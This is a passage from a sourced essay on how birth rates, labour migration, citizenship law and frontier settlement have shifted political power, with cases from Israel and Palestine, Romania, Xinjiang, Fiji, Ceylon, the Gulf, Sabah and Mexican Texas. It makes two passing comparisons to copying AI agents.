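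But Fargues also found that Palestinian birth rates diverged after the conflict scattered Palestinians among places with different living conditions. If national feeling had been the main influence, people who shared it should have had more similar birth rates. Muslim citizens of Israel also have different birth rates in different regions. In 2025 they averaged 4.55 children per woman in the Southern District, home to many Bedouin, and 1.63 in the Tel Aviv District, according to All Israel News' *Surprising statistics for Israel's Muslim population* (2026).

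Birth rates then fell even though the conflict continued. In Gaza the rate was 8.3 births per woman in the early 1990s, during the first Palestinian uprising. By 2018 the average for the occupied territories was 4.1. The demographer Marwan Khawaja told the journalist that the main reason was a fall in marriage as the economy worsened, since contraceptive use had hardly changed. The latest figure from the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, 3.8, covers 2017–2019, before the war in Gaza.

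Inside Israel, Jewish women now have more children on average than Muslim women, a reversal since the 1990s. Muslim women averaged 4.67 children in that decade and Jewish women 2.62, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Fertility Rates for Women in Israel by Population Group, Religion, and Year*. In 2025 Muslim women averaged 2.76 and Jewish women 3.08. The Muslim population still grew faster that year, by 1.8 per cent against 1.2, because a larger share of Muslims were young enough to have children.

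Palestinians and Jews are now close to equal in number between the Jordan and the Mediterranean. WAFA (2026), the Palestinian news agency, reports 7.4 million Palestinians there at the end of 2025, while The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026) puts Israel's Jewish population at 7.35 million in July 2026. The Jerusalem Center for Foreign Affairs, an Israeli policy institute, disputes the Palestinian count. It argues in *PA Admits Inflating Palestinian Population in Judea and Samaria* that preparations for local elections implied at most 2.9 million people in the West Bank, over half a million fewer than the official total.

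Near-equality in numbers has not brought equal power, because Palestinians in the occupied territories cannot vote in Israeli elections. Their numbers have mattered mainly because many Israelis came to support a Palestinian state when they expected an Arab majority, which they did not think Israel could rule while remaining both Jewish and democratic. Forecasts of births can therefore influence borders decades before the children could vote, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

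### "Wombfare" and the religious

The title of *Wombfare*, by the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft (2021), means the use of fertility as a political weapon to defeat rival ethnic or religious groups. Toft argues that wombfare can lead to civil war, and she examines Lebanon, Israel and Palestine, fundamentalist Christians in the West, and Mormons in the United States. Her earlier essay *The State of the Field* explains that democracy raises the stakes because majority rule gives each group a reason to watch the size of the others. In Lebanon, religious communities shared power in proportion to their numbers, and the Muslim population grew faster than the Christian one. The Christians who controlled the census would not admit this, and the resulting grievance helped cause civil war.

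Lebanon is good evidence that uneven population growth can be dangerous, but weaker evidence of wombfare, which requires people to have children in order to win. Lebanese Muslims were on average poorer and more rural than Christians, so they would have had larger families anyway. Many Christians also emigrated. Toft wrote in the earlier essay that there was surprisingly little sustained research on the subject and that it was hard to separate demographic causes of war from others.

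In *Shall the religious inherit the Earth* (2010), Eric Kaufmann, also a political scientist, makes a broader claim that does not depend on anyone having a plan. He observes that secular people have too few children to replace themselves, while strict religious groups have many. In *Battle of the babies*, a New Humanist interview, he says that the groups to watch live apart, marry among themselves and keep most of their children in the faith. The Amish, a Protestant group that rejects much modern technology, grew from 5,000 to 250,000 in a little over a century without seeking converts.

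His forecasts have done badly where people can easily leave their religion. He expected the share of Americans with no religious affiliation to rise from about 14 to 17 per cent by 2050, but it had reached 29.7 per cent by 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). The unaffiliated share of the world's population also rose between 2010 and 2020, from 23.3 to 24.2 per cent, even though unaffiliated people were older than average and had fewer children. Among adults under 55 in 117 countries and territories, 3.2 people had left religion for every person raised without one who had joined.

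Births have fallen in strict groups too. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks Kaufmann's examples one by one. Mormons, who are also one of Toft's cases, recorded 121,000 new children in 2010 and 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced the number further. Amish families have also shrunk, though they remain large. According to the essay, the religious share of the world's population may still rise for some decades, but mainly because Africa's population is growing while East Asia's shrinks, a cause Kaufmann hardly discussed.

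His best case is the Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts their number at 1.45 million, or 14.3 per cent of the population, up from 750,000 in 2009. Haredi women have an average of 6.5 children, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women. The two Haredi parties' combined vote rose from 8.2 per cent in 1992 to 14.1 per cent in 2022, although one of them, Shas, also has many non-Haredi voters. Political influence may in turn help sustain the community's way of life. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83 per cent in the decade to 2023, and Cahaner and Malach think more state support was probably the reason.

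Work and schooling have changed Haredi families less than one might expect. Women's employment rose from 47 to 81 per cent, while their fertility fell only from 7.2 children per woman in 2000 to 6.5 in 2022, according to Ynetnews' *Israel’s high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn*. Yet Kaufmann overestimated even Haredi growth. He predicted a Haredi majority in Israel by 2050, but the Israel Democracy Institute now expects almost one in four, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*. That may also be too high, since Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects that Haredi fertility will fall to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s, based on how many children women in their twenties are having.

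### What governments can force

In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government in Romania issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women under 45 with fewer than four children. Abortion had been the main form of birth control, and contraceptives were scarce. Births almost doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the total fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7.

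The effect soon wore off as couples took more care to avoid pregnancy and women found illegal abortions. The rate was below three by 1970 and close to two by 1983, with the ban still in force. In response, the government tightened the rules and sent doctors into workplaces to check women for pregnancy. By common estimates, about 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before a new government lifted the ban in December 1989. Ceaușescu wanted a larger workforce and a stronger nation, and the decree covered Romanians, Hungarians and Roma alike, so it was not an attempt to change the balance between groups. It also did not win him loyal citizens, as many of the young people who protested against him in 1989 belonged to the large generation born after the decree.

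China's government, by contrast, has reduced births in Xinjiang. Its birth limits used to be looser for Uyghurs and other minorities than for the Han. In 2017 the regional government set the same limits for everyone, two children in towns and three in the countryside, and began to enforce them much more strictly. Official figures show that Xinjiang's birth rate fell by 49 per cent, from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while the rate for the whole country fell by less than a fifth. The steepest falls were in the mainly Uyghur south.

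In 2020 the German researcher Adrian Zenz used Chinese documents and statistics to argue that officials had brought this about through forced sterilization, compulsory intrauterine devices (IUDs) and detention for having too many children. The Associated Press published interviews that year with women who described forced procedures and pregnancy checks. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office found credible indications that authorities had enforced birth limits coercively since 2017. The UN office did not use the word genocide, which the United States government had already applied to China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

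China denies all of this and accuses Zenz of fabricating evidence. It attributes the fall in the birth rate to equal enforcement of the law, later marriage, better education and the decline of religious extremism, and says the Uyghur population grew by 25 per cent between 2010 and 2018. But most of that growth came before the new enforcement began, and later marriage and better education rarely halve a birth rate in two years.

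In one of his best-known figures, Zenz calculated that Xinjiang, with under 2 per cent of China's people, accounted for 80 per cent of the country's net increase in IUDs in 2018. Chinese officials answered that the region had only 8.7 per cent of new insertions. Both figures may be right, because Zenz subtracted removals, which were common elsewhere after China relaxed its one-child policy. Even the official figure is more than four times Xinjiang's share of the population.

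A government can prevent births quickly because a single procedure may stop a woman from having children for years. To raise births, it needs couples to cooperate for decades, and they often don't. Saudi Arabia banned oral contraceptives in 1975 and gave male guardians extensive control over women's lives, but fertility still fell steadily. Sapir's *Faith and Fertility in Israel* notes that Iranian women had 6.5 children on average at the time of the 1979 Islamic Revolution and now have about as many as American women. Even when leaders persuade their followers to have large families, they cannot add voters as fast as an operator can copy AI agents. By the time the children can vote, they may have moved away, left the faith or decided to have small families themselves.

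## When do imported workers or new citizens change who governs?

Migrants who arrive unarmed and live under someone else's laws seem able to change who governs only if the state gives them a legal status that carries political rights, however many of them come. Children of citizens can normally vote when they grow up, but a worker from abroad may stay for forty years without getting the vote, and in some countries the worker's grandchildren don't get it either. Settlers who bring weapons and set up their own government, as in Australia, don't need such a status.

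Employers and colonial officials brought large numbers of such people to Fiji, Ceylon and the Gulf, with very different political results.

### The vote and the army in Fiji

Fiji's leading chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874. The Colonial Office wanted the colony to cover its own costs, so the colonial government recruited workers in India to grow sugar. About 60,000 came between 1879 and 1916 under contracts of indenture that usually tied them to a plantation for five years. The Lowy Institute's *Two dates, one wound* (2026) describes the system as a form of servitude. Most stayed when their contracts ended, and many of their descendants leased farms from indigenous Fijians.

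According to the Fiji Bureau of Statistics' *Key Statistics* (2012), Indians made up 0.5 per cent of the population in 1881 and 46.4 per cent in 1946, the first census in which they outnumbered indigenous Fijians. By 1966 they had reached 50.5 per cent. Their share grew through immigration, but also because the indigenous population fell by more than a quarter between 1881 and 1921, largely from diseases from abroad, and the Indian population later had a higher birth rate.

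At independence in 1970, Fiji's lower house had 52 seats, with 22 reserved for indigenous Fijians, 22 for Indians and eight for everyone else. Because these shares were fixed, Indians could not gain seats by having more children. But voters of all groups elected the members for 25 of these seats, and a party could win those by combining Indian votes with some indigenous ones.

The Alliance, which most indigenous Fijians supported, governed for almost all of the next 17 years. It came close to losing power in April 1977, when the mainly Indian National Federation Party won half the seats. The constitutional lawyers Cottrell and Ghai write in *Between Coups* that the party hesitated for a few days over forming a government, and the governor-general then asked the Alliance to form one instead.

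In late 1986 the Federation formed a coalition with the new, union-backed Fiji Labour Party. The coalition, led by Timoci Bavadra, an indigenous Fijian doctor, won 28 seats in the April 1987 election. *Before the Storm* (Lal, 1988) breaks down the vote. In the seats where only Indians voted, the coalition won 82.9 per cent, slightly less than the Federation had won in 1982. In the seats where only indigenous Fijians voted, it won 9.6 per cent, up from the Federation's 0.8 per cent in 1982. The Alliance's share in those seats fell from 83.7 to 76.6 per cent. Turnout dropped sharply in both groups. In Suva, the capital, where the Alliance had always won narrowly, only 60 per cent of voters took part and the Alliance lost.

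The coalition needed Indian votes to win in 1987, but population growth does not explain its victory, because the Indian share of the population had been falling for twenty years. The Alliance lost because some indigenous Fijians switched sides or did not vote.

Bavadra appointed seven indigenous and seven Indian ministers. Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew him on 14 May, a month after Bavadra took office. Indigenous nationalists had petitioned for a constitution under which their people "must always control the government". Many of them feared for their land, although no government could change the main laws protecting it unless senators nominated by the chiefs consented. Lal puts more weight on the ambitions of Alliance politicians who had lost their posts and then helped organize the unrest.

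The army Rabuka used was overwhelmingly indigenous. According to Cottrell and Ghai, Indians had shown little enthusiasm for fighting for the British Empire, partly because it offered them worse terms than it offered Europeans, and the authorities had not much wanted Indian soldiers in the Second World War. In September 1987 the two sides agreed to share an interim government, but Rabuka staged a second coup on the day they were due to announce it. Lal (1993) writes in *Chiefs and Indians* that the constitution that followed entrenched indigenous political supremacy.

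A less discriminatory constitution replaced the earlier one in the late 1990s, and in 1999 Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A year later, armed indigenous nationalists held him hostage in parliament, and the army then took power. During the crisis, according to Refworld's *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples*, attackers beat and raped many Indo-Fijians and burned their property.

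Tens of thousands of Indo-Fijians emigrated after the coups. Between 1986 and 2007 the Indo-Fijian population fell by 10 per cent while the indigenous population grew by 44 per cent, so indigenous Fijians became the majority again. Legal status had allowed the descendants of imported workers to help elect a government, but it did not stop an army with hardly any Indo-Fijian members from removing that government.

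Rabuka, who led elected governments from 1992 to 1999, is prime minister again. He wants to replace the 2013 constitution, under which all citizens are called Fijians. Samoa News' *Who is a 'Fijian'?* (2026) reports that one politician called the shared name a "technical genocide" of the indigenous people, while Indo-Fijians argued for keeping it. The government planned a referendum for 9 December 2026 if parliament passed its bill. Fiji Sun's *Fiji referendum vote set for December 9* (2026) adds that a general election is due by early February. fijivillage's *Political leaders questioned over fear faced by Indo-Fijians during elections* (2026) shows that many Indo-Fijians still regard elections as dangerous.

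### How Ceylon took the vote back

From the 1830s, British planters brought Tamils from southern India to work on Ceylon's coffee estates, and later its tea and rubber estates. By the mid-1940s these "Indian Tamils" were more than a tenth of the population. They were a separate community from the Tamils who had lived in the north and east of the island for centuries.

Many Indian Tamils could vote under British rule. In 1947 they chose seven of the 95 elected members of parliament, according to Tamil Nation's *Plantation Tamils*. Their numbers might have given them more, since the plan for the new constitution had envisaged 12 seats for them in a house of 101, according to Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Tamils of Recent Indian Origin and Citizenship* (2023). Estate workers also helped left-wing candidates in other districts, which worried the conservative government of D. S. Senanayake.

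Senanayake had already discussed the workers' future with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's leader. Daily FT's *A sad sorry tale of two lands* says Senanayake offered to let married people apply for citizenship after seven years in Ceylon and single people after ten, if they could prove adequate means and had followed Ceylonese marriage law. Nehru refused. India maintained that the workers had a right to live in Ceylon as citizens, and Ceylon that India was responsible for taking them back.

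Ceylon became independent in February 1948 and passed its Citizenship Act later that year. To qualify for citizenship, people born on the island now had to show with documents that their father, or both their paternal grandfather and great-grandfather, had also been born there. Most estate workers were illiterate and had few records of their families' births. A 1949 law then restricted the vote to citizens. Another 1949 law let Indian residents apply for citizenship, but officials accepted only about one applicant in six over the next decade or so. Indian Tamils won no seats in the 1952 election.

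Disenfranchising the workers gave their neighbours, who were mostly Sinhalese, more voting power. Officials still drew electoral districts by total population, so the workers added to the number of seats in the tea country but couldn't vote on who filled them.

Ceylon's constitution forbade parliament to place restrictions on one community that others did not face. Indian Tamils argued that the new laws did this, and an official revising the voters' list agreed. The Supreme Court overruled him in 1951 (LawNet, *Mudanayake et al. Petitioners and Sivagnanasunderam et al. Respondents*, 2016), and the Privy Council in London dismissed a further appeal. The laws did not mention Tamils, and the judges thought that any legislature was entitled to define its own citizens. Their reading of the text was defensible, but it ignored the laws' purpose. According to Daily FT, Senanayake had wanted a law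 under which as few of the workers as possible would qualify for citizenship.

The economy depended on the estate workers' labour, which gave them leverage that Aboriginal people driven off sheep country lacked. An essay in Colombo Telegraph (2026) estimates that the estate workers earned 65 per cent of the country's foreign exchange until the mid-1960s. They could strike for higher wages, but the estates could keep producing tea whether or not they voted, so employers had little reason to defend the workers' citizenship.

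In 1964 the two governments divided most of the stateless population between them without consulting the people involved. India agreed to take 525,000 people and Ceylon 300,000, and they postponed a decision on another 150,000. Many of those Ceylon sent to India had never lived there. In 2003, 55 years after the original act, a new law gave citizenship to more than 90,000 people who were still stateless.

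### Foreign majorities in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They build the cities, staff the hospitals and manage many of the companies, but they have no part in choosing the government.

Citizenship in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates passes mainly from father to child. Qatari law requires most foreigners to live there for 25 years before they can apply, and even those who succeed cannot vote. Since 2021 the Emirates have offered citizenship to investors, scientists and artists whom officials nominate. A foreigner's right to stay usually depends on a job or an investment, and the government can deport workers who organize. In August 2022, Qatar detained at least 60 migrants who had protested in Doha over unpaid wages, and it deported some of them.

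These foreigners cannot vote, however many there are, and neither could AI agents under present law. But citizens have little political power in these countries either, which makes the Gulf a weaker test of the claim about legal status. Hereditary rulers govern both countries. The Emirates' Federal National Council is only advisory, and a limited group of citizens elects half its members. Qatar held its first election for its legislative council in 2021, then abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024.

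For most citizens, nationality matters more as a claim on oil and gas revenue than as a source of political power. The state distributes this revenue through public jobs, land and subsidies. If the government naturalized everyone, each citizen's share would be much smaller. Citizens therefore have a reason to keep citizenship closed even though they do not choose their rulers.

### Identity cards in Sabah

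A government can also hand out citizenship to create voters. Many people in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, believe that federal officials did this from the 1980s on.

In 1985 Parti Bersatu Sabah (PBS) won control of the Malaysian state of Sabah. Its strongest support came from the Kadazandusun, an indigenous people who are mostly Christian. Meanwhile, large numbers of Muslims were arriving from Indonesia and from the southern Philippines, where there was a war. The alleged plan, which Malaysians call Project IC (short for "identity card"), was to give these immigrants identity cards so that they could vote to replace PBS with parties led by Muslims.

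Such a scheme would not need to be large. If 12,000 people vote in a district and one party leads its only rival by 600, 601 more votes for the rival change the result. Judicial evidence indicates that ineligible people voted in at least one district. In 2001 a High Court judge annulled the 1999 state election result in Likas after finding non-citizens on the electoral roll.

The federal government appointed a royal commission in 2012. Anand (2014), in *The Sabah RCI report in a nutshell*, reports that its five members heard 211 witnesses and that nobody took the blame. Former registration officials described issuing papers to immigrants. Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister from 1981 to 2003, blamed government officers and testified that he had not heard of Project IC "until recently", according to Malay Mail (2014).

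The commission's report, released in December 2014, confirmed that foreigners had illegally obtained Malaysian identity documents on a large scale, but it was less clear about Project IC. The group Lawyers for Liberty quoted a finding that the project "more likely than not" existed, in a statement reposted in whchengsocdem's *'Project IC' had hand in Sabah's politics* (2014). Yet the commission also concluded that people had issued the cards for profit, not for political reasons. According to Astro Awani's *RCI report* (2014), the commission found no such project. These accounts are probably compatible if the commission accepted that officials had sold cards in an organized way, but not that politicians had ordered the sales.

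The RCIIIS did not establish how many illegal immigrants were on the electoral rolls. This is the main complaint in *The RCIIIS was a total cop-out on the fundamental question*, a statement by Lim, a leading opposition politician. Without that number, nobody can say how many elections the cards decided. The cards did not bring down PBS on their own, since the party narrowly won the 1994 election and lost power a few weeks later when its own members defected. In Aliran's *Sabahans' vote devalued by dirty electoral roll*, the election-reform group Bersih 2.0 demands court proceedings to identify the masterminds.

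Much of the immigration had ordinary causes. The commission found that foreigners stayed for work and for social reasons, and politicians may have exploited this movement without starting it. Astro Awani cites figures showing that 457,850 Indonesians entered Sabah between 1996 and 2000 and only 228,366 went home.

Sabah also shows that immigrants' rights depend on the status officials recognize. An immigrant with an improperly issued card could vote, at least until someone challenged it. UNHCR's *Malaysia* (2014) notes that Filipino refugees without papers had no legal right to work or access to education and could be arrested. It adds that the government might revoke illegally obtained cards after a review proposed by the commission. Immigrants whose cards may have helped one side win could therefore lose the rights those cards gave them.

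### New Sunni citizens in Bahrain

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, and most citizens are probably Shia, though the government does not regularly publish figures by sect. The opposition accuses the government of eroding the Shia majority by naturalizing Sunnis from Jordan, Syria, Yemen and Pakistan, many of whom serve in the police and army.

Salah al-Bandar, a British adviser to the government, made the most detailed allegations in 2006, in a report of more than 200 pages that described a secret network around a member of the royal family. The network's alleged aims included manipulating elections and changing the balance between the sects, partly through naturalization. The government deported al-Bandar and accused him of breaking the law. The official at the centre of the report denied the claims, and a court forbade the press to discuss them. No independent inquiry has tested his documents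 in public.

Bahrain's census counted about 406,000 citizens in 2001 and 568,000 in 2010. If births and deaths alone had increased the citizen population by 2.5 per cent a year, it would have reached about 507,000. Naturalization is the most likely explanation for most of the remaining 60,000 or so. But the census does not show their sect, and a slightly different assumption about births would change the number by thousands.

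The government replies that it grants citizenship under a 1963 law and does not discriminate by sect. That law requires 15 years of residence from Arabs and 25 from others, but lets the ruler make exceptions. In the early 2000s the government did naturalize thousands of stateless residents of Persian origin, most of them Shia. It is plausible that the government selectively naturalized Sunnis, and secrecy about the figures makes this hard to rule out. The opposition has not proved how many people were naturalized this way or that the main purpose was to change the majority.

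Bahrain's appointed upper house can block the elected one, so a Shia majority in the lower house could not have governed. The royal family may therefore have benefited less from new citizens' votes than from foreign-born Sunnis in the security forces, who may have protected the monarchy more directly when mass protests broke out in 2011. Bahrain also withdrew the nationality of nearly 1,000 people, including many Shia activists, between 2012 and 2019. The king then restored it to 551 of them.

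### Kuwait's withdrawals since 2024

Kuwait has revoked citizenship on a far larger scale. Basir (2026), in *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*, gives a total of 71,059 people between March 2024 and April 2026, without saying who compiled it. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, gives an estimate of 70,000, or 250,000 to 300,000 including dependants. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) puts the number of Kuwaiti citizens at about 1.5 million, so the estimate including dependants would equal a sixth to a fifth of that number.

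Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) gives a more cautious total of over 50,000. Withdrawals have continued since then. In late November the official gazette announced that another 27 people had lost their nationality for taking a foreign one, according to Okaz's *حصلوا على جنسية أجنبية فسحبت الكويت جنسياتهم.. ما مصير الأبناء؟*.

Kuwait's government says it is revoking citizenship to correct forgery, fraud and unauthorized dual nationality. Some cases no doubt fit that description, but the government has also cancelled the citizenship of women who gained it by marrying Kuwaitis, going back to 1987, and the law allows withdrawal for acts against the state's "supreme interests". Stockwood reports that those affected include activists, opposition figures and former members of parliament, and that people named on the published lists cannot challenge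 the decision in court.

The campaign is not clearly aimed at one ethnic or religious group, but it could still change who holds power. Kuwait had the most influential elected parliament in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in May 2024, and most of the citizenship withdrawals have taken place since then. If he restores parliament, he will already have removed some people from the electorate.

### The cost of exclusion

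Ceylon's government prevented a shift in power by denying rights to people whose families had lived and worked there for generations. Rabuka did much the same in Fiji, where the Indians he pushed out of government were mostly the grandchildren or great-grandchildren of the original labourers. Gulf rulers also deny political rights to residents born in their countries.

Besides the vote, Kuwaitis who lose their nationality can lose access to banking, schooling, health care, jobs and pensions, because all of these require a valid identity document. Stockwood writes that the authorities ask them to sign a "voluntary" waiver and then give them a year to recover their original nationality or obtain another. Someone whose grandfather became Kuwaiti may have no other nationality to recover.

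The one serious argument for exclusion in Fiji and Ceylon was that colonial governments and planters had brought in the workers without asking the residents, who did not want an empire's labour policy to determine who would govern them after independence. Indigenous Fijians also knew what had happened to the Māori. But Cottrell and Ghai point out that the Indians had not driven indigenous Fijians off their land, most of which they still owned. It was also wrong to blame the labourers, who had no more control over colonial policy than the residents did. Many had signed their contracts because they were poor.

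A state can tell imported workers before they come that they will have to leave, so a worker who accepts a three-year contract has at least been warned. Such a warning cannot justify withdrawing citizenship from people who already have it, or refusing it indefinitely to children who grow up in the country. A government that wants foreign labour without adding voters has to either keep replacing its workers before they settle or rule over a growing number of permanent residents without rights.

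## Do settlers obey the powers that sponsored them?

Ceylon's estate workers, who had no weapons, lost the vote soon after independence. Frontier settlers are harder to control because their sponsor wants them to hold territory, so it gives them land and often lets them run their own militia and local government.

Settlement is a problem of delegation. A government that can't police a distant region relies on people who live there. It wants a loyal frontier at low cost, while they want land, good prices and few rules. New arrivals depend on the sponsor for almost everything, but twenty years later they may have their own income, arms, courts and political allies. In British legend, King Vortigern hired Saxon mercenaries to defend his country, and they took much of it for themselves.

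Suppose a rule costs a settler family $100 a year, perhaps because it forbids trade across a border. If the sponsor provides protection and markets worth $150 a year, and can withdraw them, the family is better off obeying. Once the family has a local militia and foreign customers, the sponsor's help may be worth only $40 a year. The family then gains $60 a year by ignoring the rule, unless the sponsor sends soldiers to enforce it. Patriotism may keep settlers obedient even after disobeying becomes profitable, but a sponsor can't count on it.

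### Mexico's contracts with its colonists

In 1821 Texas was a thinly populated province on the northern edge of New Spain, and Americans were already crossing into it illegally. That year Spanish officials let Moses Austin, a businessman from Missouri, bring in 300 families. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Texas Revolution*, they did so partly because they wanted a buffer against illegal settlers. Austin died soon afterward, and his son Stephen continued the project with the approval of newly independent Mexico.

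Mexico had trouble finding Mexicans willing to settle in Texas, so the government filled the frontier with people from the United States, the country most likely to want the territory. The Mexican population of the district around San Antonio fell from 6,400 in 1806 to 3,400 in 1834, according to a Mexican inspector whose findings William Kennedy, a British consular official, reproduced in his book *Texas* (1841).

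It did so through contracts with agents called empresarios, who received land in return for bringing families. On one day in April 1825, the state of Coahuila and Texas signed four contracts for 2,400 families. Castañeda's *Our Catholic Heritage, Volume VI* lists the usual conditions. Settlers needed certificates from the authorities at home stating that they were Catholics of good character. The empresario had six years to settle them and had to keep out criminals. Once a colony had a town, it was supposed to build a church, ask for priests and maintain a school that taught Spanish. The empresario also organized and commanded the local militia.

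Castañeda writes that only Austin made any effort to provide the schools, churches and priests. He quotes the Mexican general Vicente Filisola, who complained that neither empresarios nor settlers complied, despite repeated reminders from state officials. Many settlers swore falsely that they were Catholic to get land, and Castañeda sums up their attitude to the oath as "It is only a name, anyhow."

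Mexico had left much of the enforcement to the empresarios, who earned land by bringing families in and gained nothing by turning them away. It also had little to offer in place of American schools and markets. The inspector, Colonel Juan Almonte, found only one parish priest in the San Antonio district. Colonists in the east sold their cotton in New Orleans and spoke almost nothing but English. Richer colonists elsewhere in Texas sent their children to school in the United States. National politics made supervision even harder, as revolts between 1828 and 1832 overturned a presidential election and brought down two presidents.

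Colonists also evaded Mexico's legal restrictions on slavery by bringing in enslaved people under what they called labour contracts. Almonte counted about 2,000 black people in Texas, nearly all held under "special arrangements" of this kind.

### The law of 1830

General Manuel de Mier y Terán inspected Texas in 1828. He reported that Americans were moving in quickly and that the government had neglected its garrison at Nacogdoches, near the border. A member of his expedition expected "the spark that will start the conflagration" to come from Austin's colony, according to a diary quoted in McKeehan's *Manuel de Mier y Terán*.

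On 6 April 1830 the Mexican congress passed a law to stop immigration from the United States. In the text on the Portal to Texas History, Article 11 prohibited emigrants from a neighbouring country from settling in the Mexican states next to it. Article 9 required foreigners crossing the northern frontier to carry a Mexican passport, and Article 10 told officials to prevent further import of slaves. The East Texas Historical Association's *The Law of April 6, 1830* (2024) adds that the government offered money to colonists from the interior of Mexico.

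Historians disagree about how much of this Terán wanted. Castañeda writes that Terán's recommendations led to the law, but the website Sons of DeWitt Colony Texas says the ban on American immigration was not among them. By May 1832, according to Austin, Terán favoured repealing it. He killed himself that July, a day after asking in a letter what would become of Texas.

The ban angered the colonists and slowed immigration only for a while. In 1832 they fought the Mexican garrisons at Anahuac, Velasco and Nacogdoches and expelled most of the soldiers. According to Electric Scotland, a history website, they claimed to be helping General Antonio López de Santa Anna, who was then rebelling against the president. Congress repealed Article 11 in November 1833, but the repeal took effect six months later, according to the decree in *The Papers of Mirabeau Buonaparte Lamar, Volume I*. Immigration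 then surged. Castañeda cites an observer's estimate that as many as 2,000 people landed at the mouth of the Brazos River in January and February 1835.

By then the colonists were a large majority. Castañeda gives Almonte's total for 1834 as 24,700 people, including those enslaved. Almost 4,700 of the total were Mexicans, so Anglo-Americans and the people they enslaved outnumbered Mexicans by more than four to one. The district figures in Almonte's published report add up to only 21,000. In 1836, a writer estimated that there were perhaps 30,000 Anglo-American settlers and 3,500 Mexicans, or more than eight to one, in a document printed in *July 22 1836 to Sep 23 1836*, a volume of papers from the revolution. The Texas Politics Project adds an estimate of 14,200 Native Americans in 1836, whom Almonte's figures seem to leave out.

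Almonte also had secret instructions, which McKeehan's *Juan Almonte's Report on Texas* reproduces. The government wanted to know which colonies could best resist an army, how many men could fight and what weapons they had. It told him to promise more land to loyal colonists and to stall. If the colonists said that Texas had enough people to become a separate Mexican state, he was to offer to count the population, then take as long as he could without arousing suspicion.

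### Had the colonists ever been loyal?

Rodriguez (2015), in *Children of the Great Mexican Family*, argues that the colonists in Texas sincerely wanted to become Mexican citizens and were attracted by Mexico's weak central government. She rejects the usual view that they were an advance party for American expansion. They broke away in the 1830s to defend regional autonomy, free trade and forced labour, for many of the same reasons that Texas and the rest of the South later left the United States.

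Colonists waiting for land titles had good reason to profess loyalty, so their conduct is better evidence than their letters to officials. In December 1826, after Mexico cancelled the contract of the empresario Haden Edwards, his followers declared an independent republic at Nacogdoches, and early the next year Austin's militia marched with Mexican troops to suppress it. In 1834 the Mexican government was holding Austin prisoner on suspicion of inciting revolt, and Almonte was surprised that this had not caused an uprising. He thought most farmers opposed independence because they couldn't afford to support a government of their own.

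In 1835 Santa Anna, now president, replaced the federal system with central rule. Several Mexican states and some Mexican Texans resisted. Fighting in Texas began that October at Gonzales, when soldiers came to take back a cannon that Mexican officials had lent the colonists for defence against Indians. The Texans declared independence in March 1836 and captured Santa Anna in April. Of the regions that rebelled, only Texas broke away for good, helped by volunteers and supplies from the United States.

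If Rodriguez is right, Mexico did as much as the colonists to end the arrangement. But Mexico still had a delegation problem, because the colonists' loyalty depended on being left alone. Mexico couldn't change the terms by force once the colonists had a majority, a militia and supporters across the border.

### Britain in 1763 and 1965

Britain had already failed to hold back settlers in North America. In October 1763, during a war with Native nations around the Great Lakes and the Ohio River, George III proclaimed a ban on settlement west of the Appalachians and ordered people already there to leave. Troops from Fort Pitt evicted some squatters, who soon came back. In 1767 George Washington privately described the ban as a temporary measure to calm the Indians and asked a surveyor to find good western land for him. By 1768 the Crown itself was negotiating treaties to move the line west.

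The problem continued after American independence. Spectre notes that in 1783 Congress also banned settling on Native land in the west without its permission. Squatters moved into the Ohio Valley anyway and drew the new country into a long, expensive war. That war was the background to Knox's advice to buy land instead.

Governments often then accept what settlers have done because they fear the settlers will otherwise start a costly war or found their own state. McNamee calls this "strategic fatalism." In Hawaii, white settlers overthrew the queen and declared a republic in 1894, and the United States annexed it four years later. In 1890, the businessman Cecil Rhodes used a mining concession as a pretext to send an armed column into Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe. The British government was dismayed at first but soon went along with it, and in 1923 it gave the white settlers of Southern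 Rhodesia self-government.

By 1965 white people made up about 5 per cent of Rhodesia's population, but they controlled its parliament, police and armed forces. Britain refused to grant independence without progress towards majority rule, so Prime Minister Ian Smith declared it unilaterally on 11 November that year. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, had already ruled out an invasion. Rhodesia was far away and had a capable air force, and some British officers might have refused to fight people they regarded as kin.

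Britain imposed economic sanctions, but South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique helped Rhodesia evade them. The settlers gave in only after a guerrilla war by African nationalists had killed tens of thousands of people and South Africa had reduced its support. Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule in 1980. Rhodesia's whites defied Britain for 14 years, but unlike the colonists in Texas, they were far too few to govern without suppressing most of the population.

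### Algeria and the French army

Algeria's settlers had more influence over their sponsor than Rhodesia's did. France treated Algeria as part of its territory, and the roughly one million Europeans there were French citizens represented in parliament. In May 1958 settlers and army officers seized power in Algiers because they feared Paris would negotiate with the Algerian rebels. The crisis brought down France's Fourth Republic and returned Charles de Gaulle to office.

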